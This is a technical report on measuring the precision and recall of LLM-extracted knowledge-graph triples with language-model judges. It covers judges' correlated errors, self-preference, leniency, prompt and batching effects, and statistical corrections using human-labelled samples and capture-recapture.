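Models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options.

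After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often. Accuracy mattered more, since agreement in a typical pair rose by about 5.5 points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Highly accurate models from different companies can therefore share many errors.

Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges by using each one's answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

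Newer papers also find that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting, since an unlikely event surprises everyone, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

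These figures concern wrong answers and forecasts, not facts left out of an extraction. They make it plausible that models omit the same facts, but they are not enough to calculate a detection rate, so the example's drop from one half to one quarter is an assumption.

A developer can measure the effect by planting invented facts in the source and counting how many of the ones the extractor misses each judge lists as missing. If a judge from another family lists 60 of 120 missed facts and a judge from the extractor's own family lists 30, the related judge is worse at catching what the extractor missed. Deleting triples from a finished extraction cannot reveal this, because the extractor had already found those facts. A related judge might notice every deletion and still overlook the facts the extractor overlooked.

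### What the remedies leave unsolved

Using a judge from another family prevents direct self-preference and reduces family preference. *AutoSchemaKG*, for example, used DeepSeek-V3 to grade a Llama extractor. But models from different makers may share training data, and some learn from other models' output. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and a Writer model, yet found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

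An unrelated judge can also be worse at finding errors. If a related judge lists 12 of 20 missing facts and an unrelated one lists 8, the related judge gives the more accurate estimate of recall. Detection rates on the developer's own documents are a better basis for choosing a judge than model family. When the extractors come from several families, every available judge may be related to at least one of them, so it helps to repeat the comparison with a second judge.

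Using several judges can reduce the influence of one model's preferences. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges from different families lowered GPT-5's ratio on code from 20.15 to 4.18, which is still a large bias. The judges also tended to wrongly pass the same requirements, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most judges share.

Averaging judges' scores has the same limit. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of questions GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% below the other judges' average, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% above it. Averaging partly cancels such opposite biases, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a consensus keeps any bias most judges share.

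Voting is especially unsuitable for missing facts. Suppose two judges each list 10 of the 20 missing facts in the example, and their errors are independent. On average, 5 facts will be on both lists and 15 on at least one. Counting only the facts on both lists gives a recall of 80/85 = 0.941, which is further from the true recall of 0.8 than the 0.889 from one judge. Combining the lists gives 80/95 = 0.842. If the judges overlook the same 10 facts, combining their lists adds nothing, and recall stays at 0.889.

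The study of Colombian law shows how much a vote can discard. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For missing facts, it is better to combine the lists, remove duplicates and check each remaining fact against the source. Otherwise the combined list also collects every judge's false alarms. (The overlap between the lists can also help to estimate how many facts both judges missed.)

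Hiding authorship prevents the label effect at no extra cost. The prompt should leave out the extractor's name, and a judge that made the extraction itself should start in a new conversation. This doesn't stop a judge from recognising its own style, and it has no effect on shared omissions.

A standard output format makes recognition harder. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, which lowered the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. For triples, code can do most of the formatting by sorting them and standardising field names, capitals and dates. This is safer than asking another model to rewrite them, because a model might correct or introduce errors.

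Even in a standard format, the choice of facts can reveal which model made an extraction. In the experiment with story elements, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. The judges in that experiment showed no overall preference for their own selections, so a recognisable selection does not necessarily lead to bias.

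Extra reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues found that it made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate on instructions but did not reduce their self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and depth. This reduced the bias of four models by 31.5% on average, mostly because of a 69.9% reduction for one of them. A judge that checks triples one at a time already divides the work in a similar way.

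With enumerate-then-check, it is most important to use an unrelated model for the first step, listing the facts in the source. The model that checks the extraction then works from this list, which protects against it missing the same facts as the extractor. It can still wrongly accept an incomplete or differently worded triple, so it still helps to hide which model wrote the extraction and to use a standard format.

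## What else can change the counts when the extraction stays the same?

A judge with no preference for any extractor can still produce different counts for the same extraction. It may accept nearly everything, or accept facts because it already knows them. Its counts can also change with the prompt wording, the other facts in the same call and the model version, or from one run to the next. Few researchers have measured these effects on triples, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as grading short answers or listing errors in a text.

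### Judges that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore tested language models as judges of comments on code. Fourteen models each wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs. All 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. People had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid.

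Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no vote could have caught those.

If the model accepted 96% of correct triples and rejected only 25% of wrong ones, the precision it measured would be almost useless. Extractors with true precisions of 0.80 and 0.90 would score 0.92 and 0.94, so a ten-point difference would shrink to two points.

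Judges of triples may do better, because checking a comment on code requires working out what the program does and what the student intended. The prompt also said that a teaching assistant had written the comments, which may have encouraged approval. Some judges are too strict. The judge of legal answers described earlier wrongly rejected far more answers than it wrongly accepted. In the Singapore study, the largest error was also an underestimate, with one judge putting a model's precision at 75.2% when it was 92.8%. A developer can find out whether a judge is too strict or too lenient by adding some triples known to be right and some known to be wrong.

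### True facts that the source does not state

Judges are especially likely to accept an unsupported fact if it is true. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models from 2024 to list the statements in a summary that the source did not support. They examined 150 missed errors from each model and found that the most common kind was a true statement that the source did not contain.

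Annotators then replaced such statements with false ones, for example by changing the city where a protest took place, and the judge caught 88.1% of the replacements. It might have caught some of the original errors on a second attempt anyway, but the rate is high enough to suggest that it missed them mainly because of its own knowledge. A judge like this might accept (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris) but reject (Pierre Curie, born in, Lima).

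Some evaluators deliberately allow outside knowledge. *GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this changes the scores of triples extracted from medical papers on diabetes. The paper compared its own small extraction model, also called GraphMERT, with larger language models. Qwen3-32B graded the triples under two rules. One required support from the passage, and the other also accepted general truths that did not contradict it.

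| Extractor | Accepted, source only | Accepted, general truth allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 48.1% | +7.9 |
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 72.2% | +2.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 79.7% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.4% | 45.7% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, after cleaning | 55.6% | 71.9% | +16.3 |
| GraphMERT, after cleaning | 76.9% | 80.2% | +3.3 |

Cleaning removed triples that were invalid in themselves, such as those that misused a relation. After this cleaning, GraphMERT led Qwen3-32B by 21 points under the source-only rule and by 8 points under the looser one. Belova and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B relied heavily on background knowledge when extracting triples. The looser rule may suit a general medical database, but it hides the errors that a test of extraction should find. These scores only approximate precision because, under both prompts, the judge also had to reject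 triples that were illogical or added nothing useful.

Missing verdicts can change the counts. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Qwen3-32B's triples, the looser rule raised acceptance from 54% to 59% among triples that got a clear yes or no. The share accepted out of all triples still fell, from 49.1% to 44.3%, because triples without a clear verdict rose from 9.2% to 25.4% and were counted as not accepted. Missing verdicts were also common in the Singapore study, at 9.7%. If a program subtracts the listed errors from the number of triples, a missing verdict counts as correct instead. Submitting those triples again is safer.

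The prompt should limit the judge to facts stated in the source, but the judge may not follow that rule. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes an explicit rule to reject triples supported only by outside knowledge. However, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges tended to follow their own knowledge when an answer key contradicted it, and that the problem almost disappeared when the key agreed with what they knew. Testing the judge on a sample of triples that are true but not stated in the source shows whether it follows the rule.

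### The wording of the request

The prompt "List the incorrect facts" implies that there are some. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested this kind of wording on grammatical errors. Six models listed the errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. The prompt either asked whether there were errors, stated that there were some, or gave a number that was two too low or two too high. The table shows how far the average number of reported errors was above or below the annotator's count.

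| Model | Asked whether there are errors | Told there are errors | Told a number two too low | Told a number two too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | −1.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 | +2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −2.9 |

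Telling the models that errors existed changed the counts by less than one, and the change was statistically significant for only two models. But every passage contained errors, so the test didn't measure the effect on passages without errors, where the suggestion could do the most harm.

When the prompt stated a number of errors, the GPT and Claude models mostly reported that number. For one passage, GPT-4o listed one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it repeated that error and invented five more. A judge's prompt should therefore never include an expected count, such as the total from an earlier run. Asking for "the five most serious errors" may have the same effect, though Yang did not test it.

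Peisakhovsky and colleagues also took summaries that contained errors and told the models that errors were present. GPT-4o's recall of the errors rose from 0.51 to 0.55, but its precision fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Gemini lost 8 points of precision and Llama lost 7, and neither gained more than one point of recall. Claude's results did not change.

Asking for an overall judgment first has the opposite effect. When each model first had to decide whether the summary was consistent with the source, and listed errors only if it answered no, average recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42 and precision rose from about 0.64 to 0.76. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that models read more thoroughly when they have to list every error. Asking for a verdict on every triple avoids both problems, because it doesn't imply that there are errors or let the judge approve the whole extraction at once.

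The order of the verdict and the explanation can also affect the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges checked answers against lists of criteria. When the judges gave the verdict before the explanation, they passed more of the criteria that the answers met, but also more of those that the answers failed. The judge prompt given earlier asks for the verdict before the quotation, so reversing the two could change the number of wrong facts.

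A developer can test a new wording by running it on an extraction that people have already checked and found correct. Any fact the judge marks as wrong is then a false alarm.

### Other facts in the same call

A language model judge often grades many triples in one call, because sending the source and instructions again for each triple costs more. It writes its verdicts one after another, so the other triples and the eleven verdicts it has already written can affect its verdict on the twelfth.

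A model's judgment of an item can change when the other items in its batch change. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested this with batches of 25 items and five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to compare students' short answers with a reference answer, which resembles key-based judging, and another was to decide whether online comments were harmful. Sorting the same items into new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on these two tasks. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. With four larger models, new batches changed 6% to 15%.

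The effect was much smaller on the easy task of predicting whether a review gave at least four stars, where 3% to 4% of decisions changed. So verdicts on clear-cut triples are probably quite stable, but verdicts on implied or partly correct facts may not be.

Accuracy barely showed the problem because many of the changes cancelled out, but the totals still shifted for some models. Qwen3-4B marked 43% of the students' answers correct when it graded them one at a time and 34% in batches. A similar shift in a judged extraction would lower the measured precision by nine percentage points.

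Most of the variation came from an item's position in the batch and the order of the other items. Shuffling each batch and taking a majority vote therefore helps, but 52% to 60% of the changes between batches remained after nine orders. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading each ambiguous item in its own call. Caching the shared start of the prompt avoids most of the extra cost.

Larger batches can still be a reasonable compromise. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI agents, tested batches of 10 and 20 claims when checking reports against their sources. It settled on 20, which gave 77.0% accuracy with GPT-5-mini and cost $0.95 per 1,000 claims. That accuracy figure doesn't show how many verdicts would have changed in a different batch. Nobody seems to have measured this for triples, so a developer should grade a sample both singly and in batches and compare the verdicts.

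Asking for several kinds of work in one call can also cause errors. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, found that commercial models given only a few examples in the prompt could not reliably extract and verify all the claims in a text in one pass. The evidence alone averaged about 4,000 tokens. Newer models may manage this, but the finding is a reason to look for wrong facts and missing facts in separate calls.

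### Long documents

A long source gives the judge more text to search. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that models used information in the middle of a long input less well. A judge with this weakness could overlook the evidence for a correct triple and reject it, which would lower precision. It could also overlook missing facts in the middle of the document, which would raise recall.

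No published study seems to have measured either effect for judges of extracted facts, and newer models may handle long texts better. A simple test is to grade the triples from a short passage, then grade them again with the passage in the middle of a long text that otherwise contains nothing to extract under the scope rules. The counts should stay the same.

If they don't, the developer can split the document, but then a triple whose evidence is spread over two parts may look unsupported in both. *DEER* divides each source into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and shows the judge only the pieces that seem most relevant to a claim. If the search picks the wrong pieces, a correct claim will look wrong.

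### Repeating the same prompt

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often models changed their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from small rounding differences when a provider processes many requests together. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, where the models always chose the most likely word, processing prompts one at a time instead of together changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions.

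Totals are usually steadier than single verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which evaluates answers by chat models, repeating the same test changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the total score by about one point.

The measurement closest to extraction comes from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, in which GPT-4o Mini graded 200 answers from each task ten times. The 95% confidence interval for the average score was 0.009 wide for factual correctness and 0.021 wide for the least stable measure. These widths were similar to the typical difference between neighbouring models in the ranking, so an extractor's one-point lead may be due to chance.

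Averaging several runs reduces this random variation but does not remove the bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), repeated scoring made the judges' essay scores more precise but did not correct them.

None of these studies measures how much a list of missing facts changes between runs. A developer who tests this should compare the items on the lists as well as the totals.

### Changing the model

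A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, and a developer may have to switch models when the provider retires an old version. Yang's results show how much the counts could change. The annotator marked an average of 4.9 errors per passage. When the prompt did not say whether a passage contained errors, GPT-4o reported about 6.2, GPT-5.4 about 12.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 2.2. Some of GPT-5.4's extra errors may have been real ones that the annotator did not mark. But if a judge of triples changed as much as from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the count of wrong facts would about double with no change in the extraction.

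Other work also suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges on sentiment and toxicity, and found that the choice of model caused more disagreement than any other design choice. Newer models are not always steadier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts changed, beyond chance, after edits that should not have mattered. For GPT-4o, 8.7 in 100 verdicts changed, compared with a median of 9.7 in 100 across five judges from 2026.

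No one seems to have published a measurement of how an unannounced model update affects the counts for an extraction. Using a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk. Regrading a few saved extractions from time to time will reveal a change. Scores from the old and new judges are not comparable, so after a switch the developer would need to regrade earlier extractions with the new judge.

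### A short stability test

Three checks on a saved extraction cover most of these causes:

1. **Repeat the run.** Grade the extraction three times with exactly the same prompt and settings. Record the number of wrong and missing facts each time, and the share of triples that got the same verdict in all three runs.
2. **Shuffle the facts.** Put the triples in a new random order, divide them into new batches and grade them again, three times. If the counts vary more than in the repeated runs, order or batching is affecting them, and smaller batches may help.
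3. **Insert known facts.** Add some triples that are certainly right and some that are certainly wrong, at random positions.

Suppose an extraction has 200 triples, and the judge counts 18, 20 and 19 wrong facts in the repeated runs but 27, 16 and 31 in the shuffled runs. Precision ranges only from 0.90 to 0.91 in the repeated runs but from 0.845 to 0.92 in the shuffled ones, so someone who only repeated the prompt would have thought this judge was reliable.

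The inserted triples should include different kinds of errors. For the Curie passage, they could be:

| Inserted triple | Correct verdict | Likely problem if the judge gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (Henri Becquerel, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) | supported | too strict |
| (Marie Curie, studied in, Lima) | not supported | too agreeable |
| (Marie Curie, born in, 1867) | not supported | uses outside knowledge |

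The wrong triples should also include copies of mistakes the extractor has made. Each call should contain only a few inserted triples, since they can affect the verdicts on the other triples. The counts from this run should not go into the extractor's score, because the inserted triples can change them. The triple about Becquerel, for example, supplies a fact the extractor had missed, so the judge would no longer list that fact as missing.

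## How can the counts be checked and corrected with a small human-labelled sample?

A developer can measure a judge's errors and correct its scores by having people label a sample of the facts it has graded. A published formula makes this correction for precision. Correcting recall takes more work, because the developer also has to find out how many missing facts the judge overlooks.

### Correcting precision

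Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Let p be the share of extracted facts that the judge accepts, a its acceptance rate on correct facts, and r its rejection rate on wrong facts. If the true precision is θ, the accepted facts are a share a of the correct ones plus a share 1 − r of the wrong ones:

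p = aθ + (1 − r)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

If a judge accepts 92% of the facts, with a = 0.98 and r = 0.50, true precision is 0.42/0.48 = 0.875. At that precision, 1,750 of 2,000 facts are correct. The judge accepts 1,715 of the correct facts and 125 of the 250 wrong ones, a total of 1,840, or 92%, matching the 92% above.

The raw score is too high here because the judge accepts 125 wrong facts and rejects only 35 correct ones. The same judge would score an extractor with a precision of 0.99 too low, at 0.975, because there would be hardly any wrong facts to accept. The two kinds of error cancel out at a precision of (1 − r)/(2 − a − r), which is about 0.96 for this judge.

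### The confidence interval

The rates a and r come from a sample, so they are uncertain too. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen facts and find 350 correct and 50 wrong. The judge accepts 343 of the correct ones and rejects 25 of the wrong ones, which gives the rates above. It then grades 4,000 more facts and accepts 92% of them.

With n judged facts, m₁ facts labelled correct and m₀ labelled wrong, the variance of the corrected precision is approximately

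[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + r − 1)²

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues' full formula, which adjusts slightly for small samples, gives an interval from 0.827 to 0.923. More than half of the variance comes from estimating r from only 50 wrong facts. Judging more facts would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from about 0.83 to 0.92 if the judge graded an unlimited number.

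The formula also assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic for facts from the same document. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of peer-review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs were similar, and resampled whole papers to account for related errors. A developer can do the same by repeatedly drawing documents at random with replacement, recalculating the corrected precision each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

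### When the formula breaks down

If a judge accepts wrong facts as often as correct ones, a + r equals 1, its verdicts contain no information about precision, and the formula divides by zero. When a + r is close to 1, small errors in p become large errors in the corrected precision. In the example above, a one-point error in p moves the corrected precision by about 2 points. For a judge with a = 0.96 and r = 0.10, the same error moves it by 17 points.

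Too few labelled errors can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to film recommendations when only three of the labelled titles were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Using the labels twice

In the example, people found 350 of 400 randomly chosen facts correct, which already gives an estimate of precision. Its 95% interval, from 0.843 to 0.907, is narrower than the corrected estimate's interval. Lee and colleagues' formula uses the labels only to estimate a and r, and leaves out how many of the labelled facts were correct.

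Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with methods that use both kinds of information. One of these is PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels and adjusts for how easy the labelled sample was:

θ = share of labelled facts that are correct + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the other facts − its acceptance rate on the labelled facts)

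Suppose the judge had accepted 93% of the labelled facts but 92% of the others. The labelled facts were probably a little easier, so with λ = 0.65 the estimate falls from 0.875 to 0.8685. The method chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, λ is about zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

| Method | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' formula | 0.875 | 0.827 to 0.923 |
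| 400 human labels alone | 0.875 | 0.843 to 0.907 |
| PPI++ | 0.875 | 0.848 to 0.902 |

The difference can be much larger with a poor judge. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with 40 to 50 labels per comparison. PPI++ and two equivalent methods gave 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Lee and colleagues' formula gave intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

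Lee and colleagues' older formula stays valid when the labelled facts come from an earlier, worse extraction, as long as a and r have not changed. PPI++ gives a biased result in that case, because it needs labelled facts that are typical of the extraction it is correcting. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a fresh random sample of the current extraction.

### Choosing the facts to label

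When precision is high, a random sample contains few wrong facts. Labelling mostly facts that the judge rejected should find more, but it distorts the estimates of both error rates unless the developer weights the results. For example, if the judge accepts 3,680 of 4,000 facts and rejects 320, and people label 200 from each group, each labelled fact counts as 18.4 facts if the judge accepted it and 1.6 if the judge rejected it.

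| Judge's verdict | Facts | Labelled | Correct | Estimated correct in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,680 | 200 | 186 (93%) | 3,422 |
| Rejected | 320 | 200 | 44 (22%) | 70 |

Counting the labels without weights gives a = 186/230 = 0.81 and r = 156/170 = 0.92. With these values, the formula gives an impossible precision of 1.15. Scaling each group up to its real size gives about 3,493 correct facts out of 4,000, a precision of 0.873, without using the formula.

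The equal split also gives a wider interval, about ±0.033, compared with ±0.027 if people label each group in proportion to its size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a larger effect when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the labels were split equally between groups and 2.46 when they were split in proportion to group size. The stated confidence did not have to be accurate, because it was used only to form the groups.

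Gekhman and colleagues used weighted groups to check the judge in their question-answering study. They labelled 540 answers that the judge had accepted and 540 that it had rejected, leaving out exact matches with the key. For questions about spouses, the accepted group had 2,887 answers and the rejected group had 311,324. People labelled 135 from each. Of the 135 accepted answers, 129 were correct, which scales up to about 2,757 correct answers in the whole accepted group. None of the 135 rejected answers were correct.

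The researchers therefore estimate that the judge recognised 100% of the correct answers, though they note the true figure is probably slightly lower. The sample alone cannot show that it is close to 100%. Finding no correct answers among 135 sampled rejections is consistent with up to 2.2% of all rejected answers being correct. That would be about 6,800 correct answers, twice as many as the judge found. This is unlikely here because most wrong names are obviously wrong, but in general a small sample is weak evidence that a very large group contains no errors.

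The human labels also need checking, so two people should label some of the same facts, using the same scope rules as the judge. They should not see the judge's verdict, since *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that showing it to people draws them towards agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators labelled pairs without seeing the verdicts, but they had only brief instructions and agreed little more than by chance (kappa 0.135), which is too little for any correction based on their labels to be reliable.

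### How many labels can a judge save?

A judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed, but only to a limited extent. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that n labels combined with the verdicts are at most as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the labels and yes-or-no verdicts, however many facts the judge grades.

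For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.34, so 400 human labels combined with the judge's output give at most the precision of about 610 human labels alone. Although the judge's labels match people's on 92% of the facts, using it reduces the human labelling needed by only about a third.

Their main theorem applies when the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. For an extractor with a precision of 0.95, this limit applies even to a judge that agrees with people on 95% of the facts.

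The theorem doesn't rule out larger savings when judging is much easier than the original task, and checking a triple against a sentence may well be easier than extracting it. But in tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best current models judged much weaker ones.

Choi and colleagues asked when Lee and colleagues' formula needs fewer labels than direct human checking. The formula saved labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of a judge and an evaluated model on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for none on a harder set with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate as a judge of GPT-5.5, but using it would have required four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. These calculations left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to estimate r.

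Some methods need fewer labels because they accept a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) puts limits on the judge's possible error rates, which reduces variance most when labels are scarce. This is reasonable if earlier tests support the limits, but a wrong limit would bias the score.

### Comparing two extractors

Measuring a and r once and using them for every extractor takes less labelling, but a judge can have different error rates on different extractors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from question answering in which sharing error rates reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions 4.8 percentage points more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a + r − 1 at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using one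 set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was three times the true gap. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. Using shared error rates for both models still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A developer comparing extractors should label a sample from each and treat any small difference as uncertain.

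A statistical model can help to find such differences between extractors. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe one from the UK AI Security Institute in which people and language models both count as graders. Adapted to verdicts on triples, it could be

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + grader + extractor + (grader × extractor) + triple

The grader term shows whether a judge is more lenient than the human graders. The extractor term shows which extractor's facts graders accept more often, and the triple term accounts for some facts being easier to accept than others. The combined grader and extractor term shows whether a judge is especially lenient towards one extractor, such as one from its own family. The statistical model gives a range for each effect, so a developer can see whether there are enough data to detect it.

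Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so its value for real extractions is untested. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the grader term. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but the overall rate changed by only 4 percentage points. a and r are therefore still needed alongside the model.

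### Correcting recall

Lee and colleagues do not cover recall. The following extension is this report's own derivation, and nobody has tested it on real extractions.

It needs two more numbers. Let v be the share of the judge's reported missing facts that are really missing, and d its detection rate for missing facts. If the judge lists M missing facts, vM of them are real, and these are only a share d of all the missing facts. The total is therefore vM/d. With E extracted facts,

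recall = θE / (θE + vM/d)

With 100 extracted facts and the judge from the precision example, an estimated 87.5 facts are correct. If the judge lists 10 missing facts, 8 of which are really missing, and it detects 40% of all missing facts, then the estimated total missing is 8/0.4 = 20.

| Correction | Correct facts | Missing facts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 10 | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
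| Wrong facts that the judge accepted | 87.5 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.897 | 0.886 |
| False alarms about missing facts as well | 87.5 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.916 | 0.895 |
| Missing facts that the judge overlooked as well | 87.5 | 20 | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

Removing the false alarms without estimating the overlooked facts moves recall further from the corrected value, so a developer who only checks the judge's list by hand may end up with a worse estimate of recall.

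The result depends heavily on d. If the 40% comes from a judge finding 20 of 50 known missing facts, its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Recall could then be from 0.75 to 0.85, even if every other number is exact. The formula also needs counts from many documents, because it would always give a recall of 1 for a single document with an empty missing list.

### Measuring the detection rate

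Labelling the judge's output can give a, r and v, but not d. In the example, people could check all 100 extracted facts and all 10 reported omissions without seeing any of the 12 missing facts that the judge overlooked. Those facts are in neither list, so the labels would be the same if the judge had overlooked 120.

One solution is for people to read some sources afresh and list every fact in scope. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) did this for links between related documents. Annotators had first labelled only the links that a program suggested, so they then labelled every link in about 10% of two collections, which produced 102 and 80 links.

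If each report has 20 extracted facts and 4 missing ones, people would need to read about 13 reports to find 50 missing facts. Bayer's expert needed 25 minutes a report, so at that rate the reading would take over five hours. Those 13 reports would also give a direct estimate of recall, with an interval from about 0.77 to 0.86 if the readers find everything. This interval is slightly narrower than the corrected one, so reading the reports from scratch may make the correction unnecessary.

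The correction is more useful when d comes from planted or deleted facts, because nobody has to read whole documents. But such facts may be easier to notice than real omissions, and a fact's importance alone can affect how easily its absence is noticed. When Fox and colleagues compared incomplete clinical notes with complete ones, the best simple judge rated the incomplete note lower in 68% of cases if the missing fact was critical and in 57% if it was peripheral. In the example, if the judge finds 60% of the deleted facts because they are obvious, the estimate falls from 20 missing facts to 13, and estimated recall rises from 0.814 to 0.868.

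### Capture-recapture with two judges

Two judges' lists can give a rough estimate even if the detection rate is unknown. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and tag some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose one judge lists 6 real missing facts and another lists 5, with 3 on both lists. The first judge found 3 of the second judge's 5, so its detection rate is about 60%. If its 6 facts are 60% of the total, there are 6 / 0.6 = 10 missing facts. The two lists together contain 8, so both judges overlooked about 2.

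People have to remove false alarms first, because these rarely appear on both lists and so inflate the estimate. One false alarm on each list would raise it to 7 × 6 / 3 = 14. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded facts are the same.

The method assumes that the judges work independently and that every missing fact is equally easy to find. Neither is likely for language models, which share many errors. Suppose 20 facts are missing, and both judges always overlook the same 10, perhaps because they are in footnotes. The lists would be the same as in the example, and the estimate would still be 10. With 87.5 correct facts, the estimated recall would be 0.897, while the true recall would be 0.814.

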